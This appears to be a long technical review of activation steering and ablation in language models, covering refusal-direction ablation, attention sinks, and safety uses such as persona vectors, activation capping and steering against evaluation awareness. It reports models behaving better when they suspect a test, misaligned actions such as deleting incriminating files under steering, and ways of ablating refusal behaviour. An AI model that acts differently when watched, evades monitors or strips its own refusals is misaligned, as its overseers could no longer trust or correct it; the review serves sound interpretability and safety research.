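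In the main experiments, u pointed from ordinary requests to harmful ones. The table gives each group's average cosine with u at the last prompt token. The last column shows how much ablation removes from the harmful group, as a percentage of the gap between the two groups, so 100 percent would bring the harmful group to the level of ordinary requests.

| Model | Overlap | Harmful requests | Ordinary requests | Amount removed relative to gap |
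|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.04 | 0.53 | −0.02 | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 0.43 | −0.21 | 67% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.44 | 0.32 | −0.28 | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 283% |

In the two Llama models, zero lies between the harmful and ordinary requests along the direction, so ablation moves the harmful requests only part of the way towards the ordinary ones, and also moves the ordinary requests towards the harmful ones. In Gemma, both groups lie on the same side of zero, and ablation moves the harmful requests far past the ordinary ones. Consistent with this, ablation had an unusually weak effect in the two Llama models and produced broken text in Gemma.

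The paper instead attributes the weak effect to the direction's fixed length, since a direction of length one that points partly along the common mode has less length left for separating the groups. But this reduces the separation by only about 10 percent in Llama-3.2-3B and 12 percent in Gemma-2-9B, where ablation did too much. The sign of the cosine between u and the common mode better explains the difference between the two models, but the overlap omits the sign because it uses the absolute value.

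### When the text collapses

An added list of scores can wreck the text if it outweighs the model's own preferences. The collapse index compares the two:

collapse index = √d · |c| · (spread of the footprint) / (spread of the model's scores)

Both spreads are standard deviations over the vocabulary. When the index is low, the edit only reorders tokens whose scores were already close. When it is near or above 1, the same few tokens can score highest at every step, whatever the text. For Gemma-2-9B, √d is about 60 and c is 0.68, so ablation multiplies the footprint by about 41. If the footprint had a spread of 0.05 and the scores a spread of 2, the index would be about 1.02.

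The paper counted an answer as collapsed if compression shrank it to less than a fifth of its size, which happens when text is very repetitive. The tests covered 144 combinations of eight models, three forms of ablation and six samples of prompts for computing the direction. Only six combinations had an index above 1, all of them plain ablation in Gemma-2-9B, and about half of their answers collapsed. One answer degenerated into repeating "Here". In the other 138 combinations, the average collapse rate was 0.6 percent.

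The threshold of 1 therefore depends on a single model, and it isn't sharp even there. Weakening the ablation in Gemma-2-9B to 75 percent should have lowered the index to about 0.77, but 20 percent of answers still collapsed. In Gemma-2-2B, an index of 0.90 came with a collapse rate of about 1 percent. The index is more useful as a warning for one model than for ranking different models.

Collapse can also distort safety measurements. On 120 collapsed answers from Gemma-2-9B, one standard automatic judge flagged 1.7 percent as harmful and another flagged 98.3 percent. An experimenter who doesn't check for repetition could mistake broken text for a large change in behaviour.

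### Shifting the origin or cleaning the direction

There are two ways to stop ablation from acting on average ordinary text. The experimenter can keep u and measure from the ordinary mean, as Marshall and colleagues do. Alternatively, Centered Ablation removes the common mode from the direction itself. With m̂ as the common mode scaled to length one, the cleaned direction is

u′ = (u − (u·m̂)m̂) / ‖u − (u·m̂)m̂‖

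Ordinary ablation then uses u′ in place of u. On average, the two methods do almost the same thing, but they differ when the amount of common mode varies from text to text, as the table shows for the tone example.

| Hidden state | Plain ablation removes | Shifted origin removes | Cleaned direction removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, common mode of 90 | 27 | −3 | 0 |
| Neutral, common mode of 100 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
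| Neutral, common mode of 110 | 33 | 3 | 0 |
| Cheerful, common mode of 100 | 35 | 5 | 4.8 |

With a shifted origin, the edit treats a neutral text with more common mode as slightly cheerful. This can happen even when the difference doesn't affect the model's output. A hidden state that is 10 percent longer gives the same scores after normalization, but the shifted edit removes 3 units from it.

The cleaned direction avoids this, but its edit is slightly weaker. It removes 4.8 of the 5 units and leaves a small difference between the tones along the common mode. In general, the shifted edit is stronger by a factor of 1/√(1 − overlap²), which is 1.05 here and 1.13 at Gemma-2-9B's overlap. The measured ratios in the eight models were within 0.06 of this prediction.

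The choice of mean matters for both methods. *Centered Ablation* reports that in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing the pooled mean of both groups instead of the ordinary mean nearly eliminated the intended effect.

### How much ordinary text survives

The paper measured the side effects of ablation by comparing answers to 100 ordinary prompts with and without it. It counted an answer as rewritten if its text similarity to the original fell below 0.5. The table covers the four models with high overlap.

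| Model | Plain ablation | Shifted origin | Cleaned direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 88% | 70% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 73% | 34% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44% | 72% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73% | 72% | 33% |

Ablating the cleaned direction preserved 12 to 40 percentage points more ordinary answers than plain ablation in these models, but the difference was at most 5 points in the four models with low overlap. It also cut the collapse rate in Gemma-2-9B from 50 to 1 percent.

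A judge model usually had no strong preference between the edited and original answers, except with the shifted origin in Gemma-2-9B, where it clearly favoured the originals. No method changed MMLU accuracy by more than 0.7 points, but multiple-choice scoring compares only a few answer letters, so it can miss changes that affect most of the free text.

Besides the varying common mode, the shifted origin did poorly because its reference point was calculated from the last token of each prompt and then applied to every generated token, where it was off by about 0.2 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Recalculating it from generated text made the edit more than four times as selective in Llama and about twice as selective in Gemma, but the cleaned direction was still almost twice as selective as the recalculated version in both models. A reference point should therefore be calculated from the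 same kind of token that the edit will change.

The cleaned direction did better even for the first generated token, where the original reference point fits. In a simulation where both methods had about the same effect on the target prompts, the shifted origin changed 6.2 percent of first tokens on ordinary prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, while the cleaned direction changed 0.8 percent. Marshall and colleagues applied their method near the middle of the network, so these results don't test it as they used it.

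### Limits of the last-layer analysis

The formula holds only for an edit made after the last block, because no later attention or MLP block processes the edited state. An edit at an earlier layer also changes the keys and values that later tokens use, and no comparably simple formula exists for that case. The result about token order also assumes that the model always outputs the highest-scoring token. If it samples instead, τ makes the output less random.

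Editing so late also limits what ablation can achieve. *Centered Ablation* tests ablation on tone, using directions for happy, sad, angry and afraid built from 120 short stories for each emotion. The footprints mostly made sense, with "joyful" and "delighted" for happy and "melancholy" and "loneliness" for sad. But at normal strength, the share of stories that a judge model assigned to the target emotion changed by only 2.9 points on average.

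Ablating the cleaned direction at triple strength removed 60 percent of the emotion's words but reduced the judged emotion by only 19 points. It also rewrote more than half of the unrelated answers. For anger, the footprint was mostly the closing punctuation of shouted dialogue, and ablation moved the anger from the dialogue into the narration.

The judge model was right on only about two thirds of a labelled set of stories, so it may have missed some changes. Still, the results suggest a second reason why ablation can do too little, one that a better reference point doesn't fix. A tone is spread over a whole text, and the model can express it in many words outside the footprint.

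### How normalization enlarges what remains

Ablation at any layer shortens a hidden state to ‖h‖√(1 − c²), so the next normalization scales up the remaining components by the factor τ from the last-layer formula. They grow by 0.5 percent when the cosine c is 0.1, 5 percent when it is 0.3 and 36 percent when it is 0.68. The ablated component stays at zero, but components along any other directions that support the same behaviour become stronger.

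A high overlap can also cause this problem, because it gives ordinary text a large cosine with u. Shifting the origin or cleaning the direction mostly avoids the problem for ordinary text, since ablation then removes little from a typical state.

Researchers first studied such compensation, now known as self-repair, by ablating whole components of a model. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer caused another layer to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) ablated single attention heads and found that the final normalization was responsible for part of the self-repair.

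They first measured a head's direct effect, the amount its output contributes to the score of the correct next token without passing through later blocks. If S and S′ are the norms of the final hidden state before and after ablation, and no later block responds, the score changes by

(S/S′ − 1) · original score + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 15 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If ablation shortens the hidden state by 2 percent, S/S′ is about 1.02 and the change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The score falls by less than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has compensated for the ablation.

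Ablating a head shrinks the hidden state because the head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda studied one head of Pythia-160M, chosen as a clear example, at the tokens where it had the largest direct effect. Zeroing its output shortened the final hidden state at all of these tokens, and replacing it with output from unrelated text did so at 91 percent of them. For another head, with no later block to compensate, zeroing the output could even raise the correct token's score.

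Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across many layers, normalization offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect. They warn that the figure is imprecise, because individual ratios vary wildly and they had to cap them between 0 and 100 percent. Some of the recovery is also superficial, because the final normalization scales all scores in proportion and can restore part of the correct token's score without improving its rank. They studied heads rather than directions, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

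### Counterweights that were already there

Later blocks can also hide the effect of an ablation. Suppose a direction adds 10 to a token's score and a later neuron responds to that direction by subtracting 7. Ablating the direction removes both contributions, so the score drops by only 3. The neuron has only stopped subtracting 7 because the direction is gone, but it looks as if it repaired the damage.

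In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this accounts for self-repair in general. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge factual statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect. For each pair of true and false statements, the researchers varied these neurons' activations step by step between their two natural values.

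The contribution of most later components changed almost linearly, whereas it should have stayed flat and then risen if they switched on only after damage. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these opposed the original signal. The researchers selected components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so these proportions don't describe the whole model.

Their analysis also gives a version of the origin problem for single neurons. Suppose a neuron has a value of 8 on a true statement and 6 on its false counterpart. The neutral point is 7, so setting the neuron to zero puts it seven times as far from that point as normal, on the "false" side. An experimenter who meant to delete the signal has instead strongly signaled that the statement is false.

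Ahmad and colleagues estimate that in three of the models, normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the change in the three components they examined closely. This is compatible with the 30 percent estimate because they mostly swapped activations between true and false statements instead of deleting them, and a swap doesn't necessarily shorten the hidden state. They accept that deletion does shorten it and that normalization then has a real effect. Direction ablation is a deletion, so normalization should have the larger effect there.

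A small effect from ablation is therefore poor evidence that a direction is unimportant. An experimenter can separate the two kinds of compensation by holding the normalization factor at its value from the unablated run, as Rushing and Nanda suggest. Any compensation that remains must come from later blocks.

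## Which models are affected, and can the architecture remove the problem?

The failures described so far come mostly from ordinary pre-norm transformers with softmax attention. Some newer models normalize in other places or let an attention head produce no output, and these changes affect massive activations and sinks very differently.

### How one early layer writes the extreme values

Massive activations usually appear in an early MLP block that amplifies one direction, but the normalization before that block also contributes. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* traces them to layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. The normalization multiplies each coordinate by a gain, so a token's normalized copy is longer if its hidden state is concentrated in coordinates with large gains. At layer 7, the first token's hidden state is concentrated in these coordinates, and its normalized copy is much longer than those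 of other tokens. In earlier layers, the lengths are similar.

The effects of the two steps multiply. If the first token lies mainly in coordinates with a gain of 4 and the others in coordinates with a gain of 1, its normalized copy is four times as long as theirs. A block whose output grows with the square of its input then writes values sixteen times as large. The paper's separate tests of the two parts suggest that the MLP block is the main source of the extreme values and that the normalization controls their size.

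To test whether massive activations require the MLP, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The largest activation reached 3,818 in the standard design, 688 when a single linear layer replaced each MLP, and 637 when attention blocks replaced the MLPs. Without MLPs, the large values built up over several layers. The MLP therefore affects how fast and how large these activations grow, but they can form without it.

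### Reducing one without the other

The same series of training runs separates the causes of massive activations from those of sinks. Each row of the table describes a run with one change to the standard model.

| Change | Sink rate | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-norm) | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Normalize block outputs as well as inputs | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Normalize block outputs, and inputs only for queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
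| Squash each entry separately instead of normalizing | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Gate each channel by the current hidden state | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| Gate each channel by a fixed amount | 42.2% | 1,922 | 10.1 |
| Train only on positions from 1,024 onwards | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

Normalizing a block's output limits how much the block can add to the residual stream. With 4,096 coordinates and gains of one, no entry of the output can exceed 64, so a value of 3,818 would need at least 60 blocks that all add to the same coordinate with the same sign. Learned gains loosen the limit, which may be why values of 520 remain. The attention sinks hardly changed, so something else in the model must distinguish the first token.

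By contrast, training only on late positions made sinks much rarer but increased the largest activation tenfold. A low sink rate therefore doesn't mean that a model has no massive activations.

Ordinary training choices also affect activation size and sink rate. Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the largest activation rose to 12,275 and the sink rate fell to 33.8 percent. Doubling the training data halved the largest activation to 1,848 and raised the sink rate to 63.3 percent. So two models with the same architecture can differ severalfold in how badly an outlier would contaminate a steering vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues don't report the spread between repeated runs, so the small differences in the table may be noise, but the large ones are unlikely to be.

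### Giving a head somewhere else to put its attention

If sinks form because attention weights have to add up to one, a designer can supply something artificial to absorb the surplus. In 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues gave every head one extra learned key k′ and one extra learned value v′, which belong to no token:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ · valueⱼ + pᵢ′ · v′

The softmax runs over the real tokens and the extra key, and pᵢ′ is the weight on the extra key. A small GPT-2 with these explicit biases performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations. A learned sink token placed before the text did not remove massive activations. A likely reason is that the token still passes through every layer, so the model has to keep its hidden state distinct from those of other tokens, whereas k′ and v′ enter each head directly.

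A simpler design drops the key and fixes the value at zero. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, writes the attention weights as

pᵢⱼ = exp(scoreᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(scoreᵢₖ))

where b is one learned number per head. The sink term exp(b) takes a share of the attention and adds nothing to the output. If a head sees ten tokens with scores of zero and b is 3, the sink term takes 67 percent and the output shrinks to a third of its usual size. Its share depends on the query, because it grows when none of the real tokens scores highly. Wang reports that a mechanism controlled by the query in this way removes the usual attention sink. In models with 10 to 350 million parameters, the share that went to the sink term grew with model size.

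OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use this design. Their heads can still discard attention by assigning it to the sink term, which has no hidden state for a steering vector to alter.

### Gated attention

A gate leaves the softmax alone and scales down what comes out of it:

output′ᵢ = sigmoid(W xᵢ) ⊙ outputᵢ

Here xᵢ is the hidden state of token i that the gate takes as input, W is a learned matrix, and the sigmoid turns each entry into a number between 0 and 1. Qiu and colleagues proposed this form of gate in 2025. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) reports that it cut attention to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent and that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next adopted it.

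To remove the sink, a gate has to depend on the token doing the attending. In runs by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, a fixed gate barely changed the sink rate. Wang's gate, computed from each value vector alone, also left the sink in place. Such a gate treats a token the same way for every query, so a head that should be active for one query and inactive for the next still needs a sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that models use the sink as a makeshift gate and stop forming it when they have a real one.

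Kim and colleagues compared two public 1-billion-parameter Qwen models, one with the gate and one without. Averaged over layers and texts, the largest hidden-state entry was 87 in the gated model, compared with 11,840 in the ungated one, and the norm of the longest hidden state was 146, compared with 11,855. One coordinate made up nearly the whole length of that state in the ungated model, but at most about a third of its squared length in the gated model.

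Gating does not remove sinks completely, however. Kim and colleagues also trained matched versions of Pythia-410M, with and without the gate, on documents separated by an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, then inserted that token at various positions in a test text. In the gated model, the token was still the strongest sink in 71 to 99 percent of cases, depending on its position, but it drew 2.8 to 5.4 times less attention than in the ungated model. When they inserted no EOS token, the first position was the strongest sink in 17 percent of cases with the gate and 58 percent without it. A gated model can therefore retain a sink, possibly at a separator in the middle of the prompt.

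Even when the architecture includes a gate, the model may not learn to use it. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), small, briefly trained models had an average sink mass of 0.316 without a gate and 0.261 with one, but the ungated runs ranged from 0.089 to 0.455. The paper calls the comparison inconclusive and explains that the gates never learned to close. The models' small size is probably not the main obstacle, since Kim and colleagues saw a clear effect at 410 million parameters after 15 billion tokens of training.

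### Other routes to a sink

A fix that works in one architecture may not address the cause of attention sinks in another. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, and its heads add a learned bias to every query. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) shows how these produce the sink. The first layer's MLP turns the vector for position one into a few very large entries. The key matrix maps these entries to a key that points along the query bias, so the first token gets a high attention score from every query in most heads.

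They tested each part in the 124-million-parameter model by measuring how much attention later tokens gave to the first position.

| Intervention | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| Remove the query bias | 25% |
| Use the second position's vector at the first position | 2% |
| Zero the first token's own embedding | 56% |
| Zero the key matrix at the three massive coordinates | 37% |
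| Zero the key matrix at three random coordinates | 56% |

The sink here depends on the token's position, regardless of the word. Llama models have no query bias and add no position vectors to their tokens, yet they form strong sinks because their first token reaches the trigger direction by attending only to itself. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that many fixes will have to be architecture-specific.

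The GPT-2 result also applies to query-space steering, because adding the same vector to all queries is equivalent to changing the query bias. Removing the bias therefore steers the queries by its negative, and doing this in every layer more than halved the attention on the sink. So a constant shift of the queries can greatly weaken a sink if it is large enough and in the wrong direction.

Mamba models have no softmax attention. They carry information forward in a running state, and a layer's output at each token is equivalent to a weighted sum over that token and earlier ones, with weights that may be negative. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, still find that the first token has a special role. They prove that, under certain conditions, the directions of nearly all later tokens converge to the first token's direction or its opposite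 in a simplified model with the same parameters at every depth. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, they report that concentration on the first token grows with depth and dominates the later layers.

The theorem describes what happens as depth goes to infinity, so it doesn't imply that hidden states collapse in a real model. Partial collapse would still matter for steering, because if hidden states lie close to one line, cosines between raw states will be close to 1 or −1 whatever the text is about. The problem would be worst in late layers, whereas in most transformers massive activations fade near the end.

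### What would change for steering

The comparisons above measured attention, activation sizes and how well the models predict text. None of them involved steering, so any consequences for steering are inferred.

With the gate, contamination from sink tokens should shrink most. If the largest entry in each of the two Qwen models sits at the first token, averaging over all tokens in the earlier example's 25-token and 20-token prompts creates a spurious difference in that coordinate of about 118 without the gate and about 0.9 with it. The sink token also becomes easier to move. Adding a vector of length 10 turns a hidden state of norm 11,855 by 0.05 degrees and one of norm 146 by 3.9 degrees.

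Kim and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained linear probes to predict the next token from the hidden states of both models. On raw hidden states, the probes for the ungated model did worse than a uniform guess over the vocabulary from layer 8 to layer 28, while those for the gated model degraded far less. Standardizing each coordinate removed most of the gap, and leaving out the first token removed the rest in layers 8 to 17. The raw hidden states contained the information, but their extreme values made it hard for the probes to learn. For measurements, standardizing and dropping the sink token may therefore provide much of the gate's benefit.

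The evidence from released models is weaker. Sun, Canziani and colleagues based the third design in their table, whose largest activation was 92, on Olmo 3. Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMo-3-7B spread its variance over dozens of directions, while Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B concentrated it in about one. The agreement between the two results is encouraging, but the three models also differ in their training data and much else.

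Other problems would remain. A gated or sink-term model that keeps RMSNorm before its blocks still discards the length of a hidden state. These designs also do not move the common mode to zero, so ablation still needs a suitable reference point. Extra normalization does not make norms uniform either. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the wide variation in Gemma's norms to where that family places its normalization. Length may matter more in the Olmo design. If only queries and keys receive normalized input, doubling a hidden state also doubles its value vector, which increases that token's contribution to the attention output.

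Sink terms and gates also give steering new ways to cause side effects. Raising every token's score by the same amount has no effect in standard softmax, but with a sink term it shifts attention from the sink to the tokens, because b stays fixed. If the sink term holds 40 percent of a head's attention and steering raises every token's score by 1, the real tokens' share grows from 60 to 80 percent and the head's output grows by a third. Steering also changes the gates, since their inputs are computed from the hidden state. A steering vector that raises a gate's input from −3 to −1 opens the gate from 5 to 27 percent, which makes the channel's output more than five times as strong.

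*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* proposes a repair for existing models that requires no retraining. The repair masks the coordinates with the largest gains in the input to attention, starting at the layer where massive activations emerge. This weakened the sinks without removing them and raised a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MMLU from 53.8 to 54.3 percent. Applied at every token, the mask would also remove from attention's input any part of a steering vector that lies in those coordinates, so an experimenter would have to retune the steering strength.

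## How have safety interventions been adjusted?

Safety researchers steer a model mainly to keep its character stable or to find out whether it behaves well only because it recognizes a test. Most of their adjustments concern steering strength, and few deal with attention sinks.

### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method as starting from a plain-language description of the trait, then computing the difference between mean activations with and without the trait. Steering with a negative coefficient suppresses the trait, which can counteract unwanted changes from fine-tuning. The vector can also be used to monitor the trait by measuring how far hidden states lie along it.

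In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates a model's default assistant character from all others. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as "consultant" and "ghost", with five system prompts per role. For each role, they averaged the hidden states over all answer tokens. The Assistant Axis is the default assistant's average hidden state minus the mean of the role averages.

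Averaging over answers keeps the BOS token out of the axis, but the average still includes delimiters in the answers. A model playing a ghost probably punctuates differently from one playing a consultant, so if the model has massive activations at delimiters, the axis could partly reflect punctuation.

In their steering tests, Lu and colleagues added the Assistant axis at every token in a middle layer, scaled by the mean norm of hidden states on real chat conversations. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character. Steering away made them more likely to claim a human name or past, and high strengths degraded the text.

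### Capping instead of adding

Plain addition also moves hidden states that were already typical of the Assistant. Lu and colleagues therefore tested activation capping, which only sets a floor τ for the component along the axis v:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

With a floor of 20, a component of 12 rises to 20 and a component of 25 stays at 25. The edit works only if v has length 1. If v had length 2, the edit would raise h·v from 12 to 44.

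To set the floor, they measured the component in 912,000 answers and compared four percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability. They also report that the average default answer lies near this percentile. This is puzzling because the axis points from role-play towards the default assistant, and most of the answers came from models told to adopt another identity, so most should lie below the default. For anyone reusing the method, measuring the default component directly would be better than relying on the percentile.

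Capping a single layer had too little effect. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60 percent without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose these settings from a sweep over layers and percentiles using the same tests, so the results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new tests.

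Like affine concept editing, capping uses a reference point from data, so it avoids the main error of plain ablation. But the floor is set in raw units, so its effect depends on the hidden state's norm. Two hidden states with norms of 80 and 120 and a cosine of 0.2 with the axis have components of 16 and 24. A floor of 20 raises only the first, even though both would have had the same component after normalization in the next block. Lu and colleagues report capping results only for Qwen and Llama. Gemma would be a harder test, because Aparin and Gaintseva found that norms vary much more in that family.

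*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. The study measures the mismatch in Qwen3-32B by taking the component of a language's average default state along the English axis at each capped layer and subtracting the English floor. If the result is negative, capping shifts the model's activations even during ordinary answers in that language.

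Capping at every token also applies to the sink, where its effect can depend on the sign of one entry in the axis. Suppose the axis has an entry of 0.1 in a coordinate where the sink holds −1,264, and the sink's other coordinates add nothing to its component along the axis. That component is then −126, so a floor of 20 adds a vector of length 146, which rotates a sink of norm 1,486 by about 6 degrees. If the entry were −0.1, the component would be +126, which is above the floor, and capping would not change the sink.

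When a BOS token comes first, a single run shows whether its component lies below the floor at each capped layer.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better in the test than in real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes 100 scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave. The model took no misaligned action in any of them, but in over 80 percent it said it was probably being tested. Anthropic checked whether the good behaviour depended on this awareness by steering against 14 vectors that might represent it.

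Ten of these were features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. One feature responded to "fake or suspicious content". The other four were each the difference between two prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real scenario.

Steering against any of the 14 vectors reduced how often the model mentioned being tested. The rate of misaligned actions rose to 8 or 9 percent with the most effective vectors, but stayed between 0 and 5 percent with most vectors. Without steering, the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 percent of these scenarios. Misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent (one or a few cases out of 50) in scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime.

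Anthropic took the prompt-pair vectors from the final token. In three of the four pairs, both prompts end in a full stop, so much of any massive activation there would cancel. But each vector comes from a single pair, so the remainder isn't averaged out. If a massive activation varied as much between full stops as the largest one does in LLaMA2-7B, its values at two full stops would typically differ by about 200. Something similar could happen in Claude only if it has massive activations at full stops.

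Later tests on Anthropic's models also found modest effects. The blog thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that steering against evaluation awareness mainly made that model more cooperative with misuse and harmful system prompts. It also quotes an alternative explanation, that the model may recognize misuse partly by checking whether a situation is a test. If so, it would run the same check in real use, and its steered behaviour would not reliably predict its behaviour in deployment.

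According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, steering against three prompt-based vectors had a similar effect on misuse and little effect on deception or power-seeking. Across six steering conditions, misalignment rose with awareness, the reverse of the noisy trend Anthropic saw in Sonnet 4.5. Six conditions are too few to settle which pattern is typical.

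### Strength, positions and controls compared

The table compares these interventions on the choices discussed so far. It also includes Zhong and Li's compliant persona vector, which applies the persona method to 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

| Intervention | Layer | Strength | Tokens | Control | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant Axis, addition | one middle layer | relative to mean norm | all | no random vectors in the main text | worse text at high strength |
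| Assistant Axis, capping | 8 or 16 adjacent layers | floor at 25th percentile | all | no random vectors in the main text | no loss on four tests |
| Sonnet 4.5, autoencoder features | not named with the method | multiple of mean norm | all | ten random features of equal norm | garbled transcripts excluded |
| Sonnet 4.5, prompt pairs | not named with the method | one coefficient, raw lengths | all | none matched in norm | garbled transcripts excluded |
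| Compliant persona | layer 20 | three times a reference length | all | random direction for ablation only | 56% degenerate answers in Llama, 38% in Qwen |

Anthropic tuned steering strengths by hand to get the largest effect without much garbled text, and needed a lower strength for long conversations. It calls for more systematic ways to tune strength and detect damage. It left the prompt-pair vectors at their raw lengths, so one vector could appear more effective than another merely because it was longer.

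Scaling to the mean norm removes that problem but can make a model with large sinks look easier to steer than others. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) steers six open models from the Qwen, Olmo, Gemma and Llama families with a vector scaled to the average norm over prompts and tokens. If that average includes sinks, they inflate it, and the same nominal strength pushes ordinary tokens harder in a model with large sinks.

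#### Random vectors of equal length

Anthropic's ten random features are the strongest control in the table. They reduced mentions of testing less than the chosen vectors did and caused no misaligned actions, so adding a vector of that size does not by itself cause misbehaviour. Random features are a stricter comparison than random directions because the model uses them. But their norms match only those of the other features, so they are a weaker control for the prompt-pair vectors.

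In one steered transcript, the model deleted incriminating files without any of its usual reasoning about the decision. Anthropic suggests that steering may simply have impaired the model's reasoning. A control that also matched the loss on a reasoning test would help distinguish impaired reasoning from reduced awareness.

Zhong and Li added a persona vector at layer 20, then tested whether ablating its direction restored the model's refusals. In Llama, ablating it at layer 20 restored them almost completely, while ablating it at layer 18 had no effect. The ablation at layer 20 removed the vector immediately after it was added, and the one at layer 18 came too early to remove it. Zhong and Li instead interpret the results as evidence that the persona acts in a narrow band of late layers.

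Only the tests at later layers are informative. In Llama, ablation at layer 22 restored most refusals, and ablation at layer 24 restored about half, plausibly because the blocks in between had already carried the effect into other directions. Ablating a random direction at layer 22 restored no refusals, as expected, since a random direction barely overlaps with the added vector. A more useful control would be to add a random vector of the same length at layer 20 and count how many answers degenerate.

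#### Specific effects and broken text

A vector can also outperform a random control without representing the concept it is named after. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered gpt-oss-20b with features related to scheming and found that this increased evaluation awareness, but features related to sycophancy increased it by a similar amount. An experimenter who tested only the scheming features could have concluded that evaluation awareness was linked specifically to scheming.

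The same study gives no result for settings where more than 10 percent of the outputs were invalid code. Anthropic removed individual garbled transcripts, which changes the denominator. If 30 of 100 transcripts are garbled and 6 of the others show misaligned actions, the rate is 6 percent of all runs but 8.6 percent of the readable ones. Zhong and Li avoid this ambiguity by counting degenerate answers as a separate outcome. The 38 percent in Qwen overstates the effect of steering, because 26 percent of its answers already counted as degenerate without it. In Llama the unsteered rate was under 2 percent.

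Prompting is another useful comparison because it adds no vector and so avoids problems of scale. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trained a model to output a marker linked to evaluation awareness. A system prompt denying that the model was being evaluated almost eliminated the marker, while steering vectors were less effective. As a further safeguard, *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) tracks performance on other tasks while steering awareness up or down.

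### Sparse autoencoders and probes

A sink can distort an autoencoder before anyone uses it for steering. Training usually minimizes the squared difference between each hidden state and its reconstruction, plus a penalty for using many features. In a 100-token text with one sink of norm 1,486 and 99 ordinary tokens of norm 50, the sink accounts for 90 percent of the total squared length. An error of 10 percent at the sink adds about nine times as much to the squared error as the same relative error at all the other tokens together.

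A BOS token is the same in every text, so the autoencoder can learn to reconstruct it with a single feature. Scaling the inputs is the greater risk. Suppose the experimenter divides all hidden states by one number so that their root-mean-square norm is 1. With the sink included, that number is 157, and ordinary tokens end up with a norm of 0.32. Compared with a norm of 1, this multiplies their squared reconstruction error by about 0.1, but a penalty on the sum of feature activations by 0.32. The penalty is therefore about three times as strong relative to the error as intended, and the autoencoder may drop weaker features of ordinary text.

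Excluding sink tokens from the autoencoder's training data and from the calculation of its scaling factor avoids both effects. The autoencoder then never learns to reconstruct activations at those tokens, so its feature values there mean little. Steering with one of its features at every token still adds the feature to the sink token, so large edits should skip that token.

The choice of layer also matters. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained the autoencoder for Claude Mythos Preview on activations from about two thirds of the way through the network. In most of the open models described earlier, massive activations are still present at that depth.

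Probes that average over tokens are sensitive to prompt length for the same reason as difference-of-means vectors. If a probe has a weight of 0.05 on a coordinate where the sink token's activation is −1,264, the sink adds −63 to the summed score, which lowers the average by 3.2 in a 20-token prompt but by only 0.3 in a 200-token prompt. A safety monitor with a fixed threshold could therefore flag long prompts more often, regardless of their content. Excluding the sink token from the average removes this bias.

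### Deliberate adjustments and lucky ones

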